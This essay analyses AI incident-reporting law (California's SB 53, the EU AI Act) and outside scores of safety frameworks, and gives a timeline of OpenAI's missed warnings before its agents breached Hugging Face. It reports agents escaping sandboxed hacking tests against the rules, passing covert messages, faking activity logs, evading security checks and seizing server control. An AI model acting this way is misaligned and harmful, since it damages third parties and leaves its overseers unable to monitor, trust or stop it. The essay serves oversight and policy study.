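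The agents' conduct also closely matches the kind of danger the law describes. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it falls far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply either, because both require death or bodily injury.

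Arnold and Llerena found each part of the remaining category, deception, uncertain. Writing in July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to finish the task. Later evidence makes deception more plausible. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an August report by METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they also evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they put less effort into avoiding humans.

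Sources disagree about whether SB 53 exempts the breach because it happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's text supports them. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to get a model to deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a controlled environment.

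The remaining condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. SB 53 doesn't define a baseline for the increase. OpenAI could argue that it already knew its models were good at hacking and was testing them for that reason. But the breach was evidence of what the models would do without being asked, which a test of skill doesn't reveal. A cautious company could have reported the breach on this basis, but its lawyers could also have defended a decision not to.

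State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If OpenAI sent Cal OES a report as a precaution, the public has no right to see it. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

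Even a clear duty to report would not have brought the news out sooner. OpenAI revealed its part in the breach on July 21, and a 15-day deadline that began as late as that day would have ended on August 5. The law would have been useful in this case if OpenAI had preferred to stay silent, because it could have compelled the company to answer.

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach. He did not need the incident rules to sue. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, based on an alleged failure to secure and monitor the tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found.

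### The same breach under European law

The harm requirement is easier to meet in Europe. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, and a break-in to another company's production servers fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches well. OpenAI clearly knew of its models' involvement by July 21, so its first report would have been due no later than July 26.

The Next Web points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider has placed a model on the market. OpenAI identified an internal research model, which had never been on the market, as the main driver of the intrusion. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the intrusion to the AI Office, even though this was the more capable of the two models involved.

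GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack makes that argument much weaker, because Sol was already on the market and the Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly". OpenAI might answer that the breach would have happened without Sol, but developers could easily avoid a reporting duty that ended whenever a second model did more of the work. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that the breach was reportable, and warns that future incidents may not be.

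Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The early notice was useful, but the officials described a private briefing and further conversations rather than a formal report with required contents.

OpenAI has filed a formal report about at least one other event, in which thousands of agents used a German wiki as a message board. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received the report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), but a spokesman refused to say when, so nobody outside could check whether it met a deadline. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report about another incident, involving the code repository RubyGems, though the AI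 Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have had a good reason to treat the two incidents differently, but none has been made public.

By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The breach took place before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which gives them another point to dispute.

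### How low to set the threshold

A narrow trigger has advantages. The Frontier Model Forum warned that a broad duty to report could bury serious reports under trivial ones and make companies share less with one another. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Before SB 53 passed, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that it would make developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times.

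The objection that reporting is too burdensome is weak when the form has only four items. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting threshold to the burden, so that the state can require a short notice for many kinds of event and detailed reports only for the worst.

The concern about volume deserves more weight, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough measure of it. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, in International Business Times UK, reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by the time of the suit but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these figures, and the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. If the figures are roughly right, one of the largest developers would have filed about 80 short reports, which is a manageable number. A careless definition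 of a reportable incident could still produce thousands, since agents misbehave in small ways all the time.

Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. A regulator that hears only about disasters learns from very few cases, and the press will already have reported most of what it learns. The Next Web reports that there was a near miss before the Hugging Face breach, when an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. No American law required the company to tell anyone. A short notice to an authority might have led someone outside the company to ask whether OpenAI had closed the route, though this might not have prevented the breach.

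Another problem with California's deception category is that a developer can't decide whether it must report until it has worked out whether the model was really deceiving it and whether catastrophic risk has increased, which are questions for an investigation to answer. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of loss of control or deception, and also of events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. This is better than the present definition, but "unexpected" is vague for a statute, and a company that expected its models to misbehave might owe fewer reports than one that didn't. Arnold and Llerena also want a regulator with the power to refine the categories, which would help.

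A wider duty to report might make companies less forthcoming in other settings, but the voluntary system already discourages candour, because a company that publishes its failures attracts questions that a silent competitor avoids. When KQED reported on the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. If every developer had to report the same kinds of event, companies that disclose their failures would be at less of a disadvantage.

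### Proposals to widen the duty

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed the state's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, and had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

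The duty to monitor would be new. But SB 53's reporting rule already covers models in training, and it did not apply to the Hugging Face breach because the harm was too small. OpenAI's definition would cover this breach, and its use of the word "could" might also extend it to some near misses. It would not cover other events of the same year. A model that posts its results on GitHub against instructions has not compromised anyone's confidential information, and neither have agents that fill a public wiki with messages. An agent that breaks into OpenAI's own systems has no third-party victim.

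Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and a frequent critic of OpenAI, welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. Others suspected a company of advertising how powerful its unreleased models were. Both views can be true, and the amendment's merits don't depend on either.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' recommendations, published on November 18, would expand the incidents that developers must report and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.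 The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists these changes with independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown.

The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline. If California had set the limit at 48 hours without changing the definition, the Hugging Face breach would still have been below the threshold. Arnold and Llerena are also less concerned about speed, and think an event like that breach could be reported on a more relaxed timetable. The two positions are compatible if the 48 hours apply only to a brief notice, with a full report due after the company has contained the incident. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting", but the recommendations have no legal force until lawmakers pass a bill.

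State officials also have to read the reports and know what to do with them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Scott Singer led with a dozen co-writers, treats how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Published on November 10, the report defends SB 53 as a first step and calls on the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Its writers are close to the people who will carry this out. One has since joined Cal OES, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now runs global affairs at Anthropic. These ties make them well informed about what is practical, but a little less independent than the Carnegie name suggests.

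In Congress, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, the bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident, and an emergency order under it would require them to preserve model weights and records for investigators. HotHardware reports that the bill applies to companies that make the technology available to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Depending on how the final text defines "technology", this could repeat Europe's problem with unreleased models. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter, and a rule that left out unreleased models would have trouble meeting that test.

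## How outside assessors score the plans and the culture behind them

California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, so the public must judge a company's preparation from other evidence. Several outside groups have scored the companies' policies against a common list of criteria. The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit.

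### How a sentence becomes a score

SaferAI used 65 criteria in four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions about them. It took the criteria from an earlier paper that adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, which it calls aspirational.

A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means its framework never mentions the subject, 25% means it gives sparse details, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 90% means it gives comprehensive detail. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider".

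One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Having two people score the same text separately, rather than having reviewers check existing scores, would have shown more clearly how much the results depend on the scorer.

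To score well on SaferAI's "speak-up culture" criterion, for example, a framework needs clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees report breaches of the policy. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that staff "may anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of any potential instances of noncompliance". It also promised to protect those who report from retaliation and to send complaints about that officer to the board. It said it would not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, in a way that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly. SaferAI gave Anthropic 90%. OpenAI got 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not commit to protecting people from retaliation.

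Anthropic's 90% for its promises about speaking up adds only about 0.75 of a percentage point to its overall 34%. Speak-up culture makes up a third of the culture score, culture makes up a tenth of governance, and governance makes up a quarter of the total. The individual criteria are therefore a better guide than the ranking to whether a warning would reach the right person.

The scoring is also debatable. Anthropic only promised to "establish a policy" against retaliation, yet this helped it score 90%, while its similar promise to develop incident procedures scored 50%. Another scorer might have rated the two promises more similarly.

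### Governance and culture

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On governance, the median is 20% and no company reaches 50%. A company that matched the best score among the twelve on each governance criterion would get 75%, which is 55 points above the median and the widest such gap under any of the four headings. SaferAI suggests that companies have failed to adopt practices that already exist, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors.

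This explanation is reasonable, but the 75% combines promises from very different companies. G42 and the chipmaker NVIDIA received several of the highest marks. SaferAI acknowledges that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The table gives the scores that bear most on incidents, in per cent.

| Company | Governance overall | Escalation in an incident | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
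|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| G42 | 38 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 75 |
| NVIDIA | 23 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 10 |
| Amazon | 21 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Naver | 18 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Meta | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Magic | 10 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
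| Cohere | 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for their rules on whether a model may go ahead, but only four do for their rules on what happens in an incident. This fits the earlier finding that companies wrote these documents mainly to decide on releases. NVIDIA scores highest on escalation because it promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans.

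The "tone from the top" criterion depends on language that shows a strong commitment to managing risk, so a competent writer could quickly meet much of it. Amazon got 50% for acknowledging how serious the risks are and saying it aimed not to expose dangerous capabilities. xAI got the same for saying it takes safety seriously and for warning about misuse and loss of control.

Under the risk culture criterion, companies earn credit for activities such as training and drills, which an inspector could at least check. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored 75% for its drills and for interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory information security training, and xAI scored 50% for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

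SaferAI gave Microsoft 75% for speak-up culture because the company's existing channels for raising concerns offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. Six companies scored 0%. SaferAI writes that eight companies scored 10% or lower, but its list of scores shows seven.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more openly on expert judgement. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and sent every company a survey, to which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

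Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded against absolute standards and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averages the grades and keeps individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split panel. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI, works. Averaging limits her influence, but a company unhappy with its grade could fairly point to this connection.

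The governance and accountability domain covers a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and its record with employees who report problems. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The recommendations are more useful than the grades because they address who has the power to make decisions. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that it assess the risks of internal use before many employees use a model. The last recommendation was sensible, but it might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test.

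The institute doesn't grade incident response separately. Reporting serious incidents to governments is one of ten indicators under information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and every other company a D+ or worse. That grade also covers whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it answered the institute's survey. In this edition the institute added an indicator for how companies respond to major safety incidents, but put it under "current harms" with watermarking and military use. A company could therefore do well in both domains even if its plan for an emergency was poor.

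A single grade can hide the difference between Z.ai's incident response and its governance. The institute credits the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", which fits the drill and named incident commander that Z.ai described in the previous survey. Z.ai may be able to withdraw a bad model within hours. But the institute failed it on governance because it found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel. SaferAI, which lists the company under its older name, Zhipu AI, did not score it because the company had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

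### Where the assessors disagree

Sidhu and colleagues tabulated 11 companies' published policies on monitoring models after release, and marked each practice as explicit, ambiguous or absent. About half the policies indicated a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. OpenAI and Cohere referred to a response plan without explaining how it works. Only Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI were marked explicit on escalation and whistleblowing. The study covers models already in use, so a company could be marked explicit on every practice without having a plan for a model that misbehaves in testing.

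Assessors' results for Microsoft differ most on incident response. Sidhu and colleagues found that the company had a plan with roles for crisis managers, forensic investigators and communications managers. SaferAI gave it zero for escalation because it considered only Microsoft's safety framework, not the company's other publications.

Sidhu and colleagues give OpenAI a clear mark for escalation and whistleblowing, while SaferAI gives it 25% for speak-up culture. Sidhu and colleagues recorded whether a channel existed, and SaferAI also asked what protection the company promised to people who used it.

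The disagreement over xAI is harder to dismiss. SaferAI gave the company 58% for culture, the second highest of the twelve scores it gave, but the Future of Life Institute failed it on governance and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI's framework contains the promises SaferAI was looking for, including protection for whistleblowers, but they are of little use if the company employs hardly anyone to act on a warning.

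SaferAI gave Meta zero for speak-up culture because Meta's framework doesn't mention the subject. The institute found Meta's separate whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Both rankings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence when assessing safety frameworks, although the institute's own panel gave the grades. The assessors' shared complaint that companies publish too little about who would do what in an emergency is better supported.

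### Good drafting and good practice

The main objection to these scores is that companies earn them for what they write. G42 came third overall and second on governance in SaferAI's ratings, but SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Even if SaferAI scored it fairly, G42 had help from people who knew what a good framework should contain, and its score doesn't show whether its staff follow the document.

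Companies also break written promises. SaferAI itself points out that xAI released Grok 4 without the document of test results that its framework had led people to expect. A score can also be too low, since a careful company may publish very little.

SaferAI accepts that it may overrate some companies and underrate others. But it says it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly, so it considers a thin framework a failing whatever happens inside the company. It left out research papers and other documents because they may describe something a company did only once, and because large companies publish more of them. In its view, only independent audits could establish whether a company is more or less careful than its framework suggests.

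This is a good answer on who may stop a model or whom the company will notify, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they have never seen. Scores also make it easier to notice when a promise gets weaker. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it had changed this to "may notify", and SaferAI lowered xAI's scores for escalation and information sharing.

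Outside assessments are much less convincing for culture than for plans. A published list of committee members doesn't show whether a junior engineer believes she can wake a director at night without damaging her career. The Future of Life Institute tries to assess culture more directly by considering how leaders behave and how companies have treated people who spoke up. Even so, it warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, and it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Outsiders can still learn something when a company omits a promise such as a clause against retaliation, which is easy to write and gives employees more to rely on in a dispute.

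OpenAI's case is a small test of the objection that low scores merely reflect poor drafting. SaferAI gave the company 25% for escalation, which was too low going by OpenAI's answers to the institute's 2025 survey. But OpenAI still had decision rights to clarify after the Hugging Face breach, so the score was closer to the truth than the company's own account. This one case weakens the objection, but it can't validate the method.

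### Whether higher scorers disclosed sooner

If the scores measure something real, companies with higher scores should be quicker to disclose incidents. The events of 2026 slightly support this. OpenAI, Anthropic and then Meta were the first frontier developers to disclose containment failures, and they also have the three highest scores in SaferAI's ranking of the five leading developers, ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI.

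Luck could easily explain this match. If the three that disclosed a failure had been picked at random from the five, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the top three. The match also depends on a gap of one percentage point between Meta and Google DeepMind, and it disappears in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, where Google DeepMind comes third.

The companies also had different things to disclose. One that runs more agents on difficult hacking tests will probably have more accidents, and a competitor that reports none may have had none, missed them or hidden them. The institute's grades take past openness into account, so any link between them and later disclosure might exist only because companies that disclosed before continue to do so.

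Speed of disclosure is even harder to compare than willingness to disclose. Outsiders need to know when each company first noticed its incident, and they usually have to rely on the company's own account. A developer also has less choice about timing when a victim has already raised the alarm than when it finds a break-in while reading old logs.

The documents had also changed by then. SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI published the outline of its response plan in a separate framework in May. A fair test would need several comparable incidents at each company, scores for the policies in force at the time, and dates that someone outside the company had checked.

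## The warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave the dates in its technical report of August 26, 2026, so outsiders can roughly follow who had the information at each point and what they did with it.

Starting in May, agents in training and testing used an internal software server as an improvised message board. Between July 11 and 13, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

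| Date, 2026 | Event | Days since the May observation |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | 0 |
| June 27 | A security alert leads to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 32 |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders open a security incident | 40 |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | 42 |
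| July 11 | The breach of Hugging Face begins | 46 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without naming a culprit | 51 |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | 52 |
| July 19 | A new alert; OpenAI starts to shut down the tests | 54 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and tells Hugging Face | 55 |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 56 |

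The breach began 46 days after the May observation and 14 days after the June alert. The public learned of OpenAI's part 56 days after the May observation. OpenAI says only that the team saw the agents "around" the time of other events on May 26, so the 46- and 56-day figures may be slightly off.

### Agents on the internet in May

OpenAI describes the May observation in one sentence, without saying which team saw the agents, how many people knew, or whether they told anyone.

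*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone for Bloomberg, reported that the company "knew as far back as late May". It is fair to hold the company responsible for what its staff knew, but only a handful of researchers may have known. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. This merges two events. OpenAI reports an observation in May but no decision, and the advice to let a test continue came a month later.

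Nor did anybody close off the agents' access completely. OpenAI's own timeline has them reaching an outside address again on June 4.

The team may have had an innocent reason for keeping quiet. OpenAI allowed some research work limited internet access, and the rules varied by job, so an unexpected connection could have looked like a configuration mistake. A working escalation rule would not have left that judgement to the team. Anyone who saw a model reach the internet from a closed environment would have had to tell a named person in security and another in alignment the same day, even if the connection looked harmless. Those two would then have had to close the route or write down why it could stay open.

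The missed report had consequences beyond the loss of 46 days of warning. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, the company began training a new "highly persistent" model on June 11, about two weeks after the May observation. That model could use the same server and read the messages earlier models had left there. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the model mainly responsible for the breach trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI also found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of that model's training runs.

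So an escalation in May might have changed the model as well as its surroundings. It's impossible to say by how much, because OpenAI also found cheating in training that was unrelated to the message board.

### The decision to let the June test run

On June 27 a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning of its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

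This decision is the most revealing in the record because the responders had correctly diagnosed most of the problem. They knew which test was responsible and what the agents were doing with the server. OpenAI does not say whether they knew about the May observation, whom they consulted, or whom they advised.

Their decision has an obvious defence. ExploitGym requires models to find and exploit security holes, so to someone on call, agents scanning a network could look like a hacking test going to plan. No outsider had complained, and nobody could see any harm that day from letting the test run. Stopping it would have lost researchers time and results.

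But the researchers had reason to stop the test even if they saw no danger. OpenAI wanted to measure whether a model could exploit a given weakness, and the result means little if supposedly isolated agents can share information. The agents were also acting outside their assigned targets. A responder who understood the test's purpose could have seen that it was no longer measuring the intended ability.

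A better rule would have been to stop the test by default once responders had confirmed that agents were using a shared service to get around their isolation. The on-call staff could still have argued for continuing, but a more senior person, preferably one who wasn't waiting for the results, would have had to agree and record the reason. Instead, the test continued on the advice of whoever was on duty. OpenAI later established that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before the alert, and the agents kept that access for another eight days.

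### A repair and a restart in July

Late on July 4, heavy activity by the agents took the server down. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control. WIRED noted that OpenAI does not explain the gap between the outage and the alert.

Staff then responded quickly and, by the standards of ordinary security work, well. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software.

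Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, the agents were on the internet again.

The responders had fixed the server, but the same models were still running the same test and still tended to attack whatever blocked them. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone had to explain the agents' behaviour first.

A sensible restart rule would have required agreement from both the engineers who repaired the server and someone who understands the model's behaviour. It would also have required a short, closely watched trial run and a search for earlier reports about the same server. That search should have found the May observation and the June alert, if anyone had recorded them where a responder could find them. OpenAI would then have had three related events to consider instead of one outage, four days before the breach.

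### Hugging Face finds the breach first

OpenAI did not notice the breach while it was happening or for several days afterwards. Hugging Face found it, and on July 16 published a notice of an attack by autonomous AI agents. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

Any company that stores data with a supplier should ask that question. But OpenAI was running hacking tests on its own agents, and eleven days earlier its responders had found that agents had taken over an internal server. Someone who knew this and read Hugging Face's notice had good reason to also ask whether the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI doesn't say whether the people who contacted Hugging Face knew about the July 5 incident. A useful rule would be that when another organisation reports an attack by AI agents, the developer checks its own running agents and recent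 incidents before assuming it wasn't involved.

On July 19, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems finally led the company to the answer. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts would have required them to pause the tests by about 12:33 unless they could show that the alert was false.

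On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They called Hugging Face to warn that it might be a victim and to ask it to cancel the credentials. OpenAI learned from the reply that it was the attacker. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up OpenAI's server name.

OpenAI then acted quickly. It told Hugging Face the same day that OpenAI's agents had probably been involved, blocked ExploitGym altogether and went public on July 21. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the model's family was shut down, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On July 29 it found another version from the same family and shut that down too. Even during a company-wide emergency, OpenAI's list of what was running was incomplete, and a shutdown order depends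 on that list being accurate.

### What the leaders knew

OpenAI says that in early July neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

That sentence could describe two different failures. If the leaders had never heard of the message board, the warning stopped somewhere below them, and OpenAI needs a better way to pass warnings up. If they had heard that agents were exchanging messages but didn't understand what it meant, they need alignment specialists to help them interpret such reports, and a faster reporting line would not help much.

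Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, supported the first reading in a post on X that WIRED quoted. He wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that investigators' theory on the day was very different from what they know now.

Accounts of OpenAI's August 5 Black Hat talk seem to contradict him. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered its models' messages and shut down the operation in early July. According to Willison's timeline, the company deleted the messages after the July 4 outage, which suggests it had noticed them.

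The accounts can be reconciled. According to the technical report, staff took the old server offline, preserved its storage and built a new one, so the messages could have gone out of use without anyone reading them. The speakers at Black Hat were also telling the story a month later, when they knew how it ended. Even so, the responders on June 27 had identified the message board, so at least some of the people who handle incidents for OpenAI knew about it then. By the company's account, their leaders were still unaware of it more than a week later.

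### Why nobody told them

WIRED asked OpenAI why staff who knew about the message board had not told Stuckey and the other leaders. A spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded sooner. WIRED called the reason for the staff's silence "unclear".

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published in The New York Times on September 29, comes closest to an explanation. The Times reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures. Several outlets, including The Straits Times, reprinted the story without confirming it separately.

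The emails were about monitoring in general. The article does not show that their writers knew of the message board or that executives had heard about the events of May and June, so it does not prove that OpenAI's leaders ignored a warning about this attack.

The story does suggest why someone might have kept quiet. An employee who has seen colleagues raise a broad concern and get an answer about the release schedule may well decide that one odd connection is not worth reporting. This is a guess about people who have not spoken publicly, and there are more ordinary explanations. The May team may have assumed that the security team already knew, or found the agents' notes to each other more interesting than alarming.

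The journalists saw the messages themselves, which strengthens the reporting. But the employees spoke anonymously, the article does not identify the executives who replied, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company took any security reports or concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

If the emails are as described, they also weaken OpenAI's explanation because staff had told some executives that the tests lacked adequate monitoring. The leaders may not have known about the message board, but the executives who had been warned couldn't reasonably take a lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong.

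### How far hindsight excuses OpenAI

OpenAI's main defence is a single sentence in the technical report, where it concedes that it could have reacted sooner to some of the early signs, but only "with the benefit of hindsight".

This argument has some merit. People who know how an accident ended tend to think that the warnings were clearer than they were. OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so its staff had no earlier example to learn from. They also had many other alerts and experiments to deal with, which the public account leaves out.

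A fair test is whether what the staff knew on each day was enough to require action, regardless of what happened later.

In May the team saw internet access that OpenAI calls "disallowed". If the staff recognised it as such at the time, they could see without hindsight that a model had broken a rule. In June the responders worked out what the agents were doing and chose to let them continue. In July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server, which would be a serious incident under any security plan, and they treated it as one until the restart.

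None of the three decisions required predicting that the agents would go on to attack Hugging Face, which could be known only in hindsight. An employee who sees a sign of danger has to report it even if she can't predict the specific harm.

OpenAI's better defense is that the information was split among different people. One team saw the agents online, on-call responders saw the message board a month later, and others dealt with a broken server in July. Quite possibly, nobody had all three facts, and each person made a defensible choice based on what they knew. In that case, blaming individual engineers would be unfair. It does not excuse the company, because escalation is meant to bring such facts together, and OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it already had escalation thresholds and response leads.

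The absence of harm probably made each choice easier. By July 7 staff had seen agents break the rules three times without any known damage to an outsider. These are the usual conditions for normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated warning signs because nothing bad has followed.

Security specialists have criticized OpenAI's response. Jake Williams, of the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked in WIRED why OpenAI was not watching the tests closely once it had signs that agents were attacking the server. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also treats the response as the central problem, whereas much of OpenAI's report covers the agents' abilities and the flaws they found.

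OpenAI emphasizes better monitoring. It now uses automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons about its task, and it says they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate itself and already knew what the monitors needed to find. Its employees had seen the problem much earlier, 46 days before the breach, and the June 27 alert came two weeks before it. The new monitors would have added another warning to the ones OpenAI already had, but somebody would still have had to decide to stop the test.

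### The repairs OpenAI promised

In August OpenAI said it would add a procedure for misbehaving models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with four parts:

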